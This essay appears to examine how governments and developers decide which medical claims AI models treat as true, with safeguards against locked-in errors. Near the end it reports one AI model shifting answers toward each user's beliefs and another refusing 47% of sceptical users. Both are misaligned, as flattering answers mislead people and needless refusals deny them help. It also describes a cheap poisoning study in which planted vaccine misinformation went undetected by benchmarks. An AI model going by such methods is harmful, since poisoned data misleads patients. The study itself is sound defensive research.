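In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma to avoid. The order covers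 only what the government buys, but agencies can charge a company for removing a model that doesn't meet the terms of its contract.

The first principle describes a good medical model well, but it doesn't specify who decides which information is reliable. A model that flatly states that vaccines don't cause autism is following the evidence, yet an official could cite the CDC page to argue that the information is contradictory and the model should express doubt.

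Since August 2023, Chinese rules have also required companies that offer generative AI to the public to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, and to uphold "core socialist values". An earlier draft of the rules would have required all output to be true and accurate, which no company could have guaranteed.

A 2024 technical standard implements this through filtering. Developers must sample each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. After collection, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 98% must pass. The banned content includes political material, such as anything that undermines national unity. For medical services and some other sensitive uses, the standard also lists content that seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or mainstream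 understanding as a risk.

This is probably the closest any government has come to requiring an official verdict to shape what models learn. It shows that filtering by verdict is practical on a national scale. But in early 2020, a standard based on "mainstream understanding" would have favoured the claim that COVID-19 wasn't airborne. The same process also removes both political dissent and medical falsehoods, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a missing claim was removed because it was false or because it was politically unwelcome.

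### Safeguards against lock-in

**Expiry dates** would force someone to reconsider a label even when nobody has complained. They work best for new questions. The WHO's position on airborne spread would have needed review within weeks, whereas a label on a well-studied drug could last for years. When a label expires, the claim should become "not currently graded" and keep its old grade in the record, because expiry doesn't mean the claim is false. Expiry dates can't protect against a source that has become less reliable. If a developer's label on vaccines and autism had come up for renewal in December 2025, with the CDC as the designated source, the renewal would have replaced a good label with a bad one.

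Consulting several independent graders would have caught the CDC's change, because the WHO, Cochrane and the American Academy of Pediatrics all disagreed with it. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many American paediatricians have since stopped directing families to the CDC, and that some are writing their own guidance.

If three graders are each wrong 10% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if they all rely on the same assumption, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time. In spring 2020, the WHO and the CDC both emphasised droplets, partly because they had inherited the same textbook distinction between droplets and airborne particles. A third agency would probably have agreed with them. Graders from different fields would have helped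 more, since many of the scientists who signed the open letter studied air and aerosols.

Published reasons are necessary but easy to imitate. The new CDC page states a claim, lists studies and gives reasons, so it looks much like a proper review. Because it gave reasons, readers could find the concession about the MMR vaccine and the selective use of the Danish study, which a verdict alone would have hidden. Someone still has to check the reasons, since a developer who accepted any page with a reference list would have accepted this one.

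**Appeal** lets people outside the institution point out its mistakes. Facebook's independent Oversight Board heard one such case in January 2021. Facebook had removed a post in which a user in France criticised the authorities for refusing to approve hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 and called the drug a cure. The board overturned the removal without needing to find that the drug worked, because the post criticised a policy and Facebook hadn't shown that it would cause imminent harm.

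An appeals process can become a way to apply pressure. The Data Quality Act lets people ask federal agencies to correct inaccurate information, and HHS used that law to justify the CDC's change. The footnote then changed again as part of a negotiation over a senator's vote. An appeal against an evidence label should therefore succeed only if it identifies a missing study, an error in the analysis or a badly worded claim. The number of complaints and the rank of the person complaining shouldn't matter.

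Keeping verdicts outside the model's weights makes them easy to inspect and correct, but also easy to corrupt, since an official can change a web page in an afternoon. Nobody can change a trained model that quickly, so storing verdicts in the weights gives some protection against sudden political interference, but it also preserves honest mistakes for longer.

A developer could get some of both advantages by delaying certain updates. Software would compare each new verdict with the old one and check whether the list of studies had changed. If the verdict had reversed but the evidence was nearly the same, the software would keep the old label, with a note about the dispute, until independent reviewers had examined the new verdict. This would have stopped the CDC's new claim from spreading automatically. It would also sometimes delay a justified correction, for example when reviewers discover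 a flaw in an old trial, so urgent safety warnings would need a faster route.

### When a system defers to no one

All these safeguards apply only if somebody grades the evidence. A developer could avoid the risk of a captured institution by training on the open web and treating all sources alike, but the model would then learn whichever claims are repeated most, and anyone with a publishing program can repeat a claim many times.

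The text available for AI training is already skewed towards unreliable sites. KFF describes a study of more than 4,000 websites in which 60% of reputable news sites, but only 9.1% of misinformation sites, blocked at least one AI company's crawler, the software that collects pages for training. Developers can compensate by giving some sources more weight, but they then have to decide which ones.

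Deliberately flooding training data with misinformation is cheap. Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using about 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. The model then produced 4.8% more harmful medical content. It still did as well as an untouched model on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests wouldn't have noticed the harm.

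Finished chatbots have become less likely to repeat propaganda. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from a pro-Russian network 33% of the time. By August 2026, popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, though the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The tests used different questions, so they don't measure the size of the improvement.

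A model with no trusted sources may also defer to whoever is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how models' answers changed when simulated users revealed whether they accepted the scientific evidence on a question. Claude, GPT and Mistral stayed close to the evidence whatever the user believed. Grok answered everyone but moved towards each user's view, and Gemma refused to answer 47% of the time when the user was strongly sceptical. Either response would be bad for a worried parent who distrusts vaccines.

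Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that keeps medical knowledge outside the model. Their software compares each medical statement in an answer with a database of accepted relationships between drugs, diseases and treatments, and flags any statement that doesn't match. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. But it would also flag a true statement that isn't yet in the database. In March 2020, a filter based on the WHO's position would have flagged scientists' statements that the virus was airborne.
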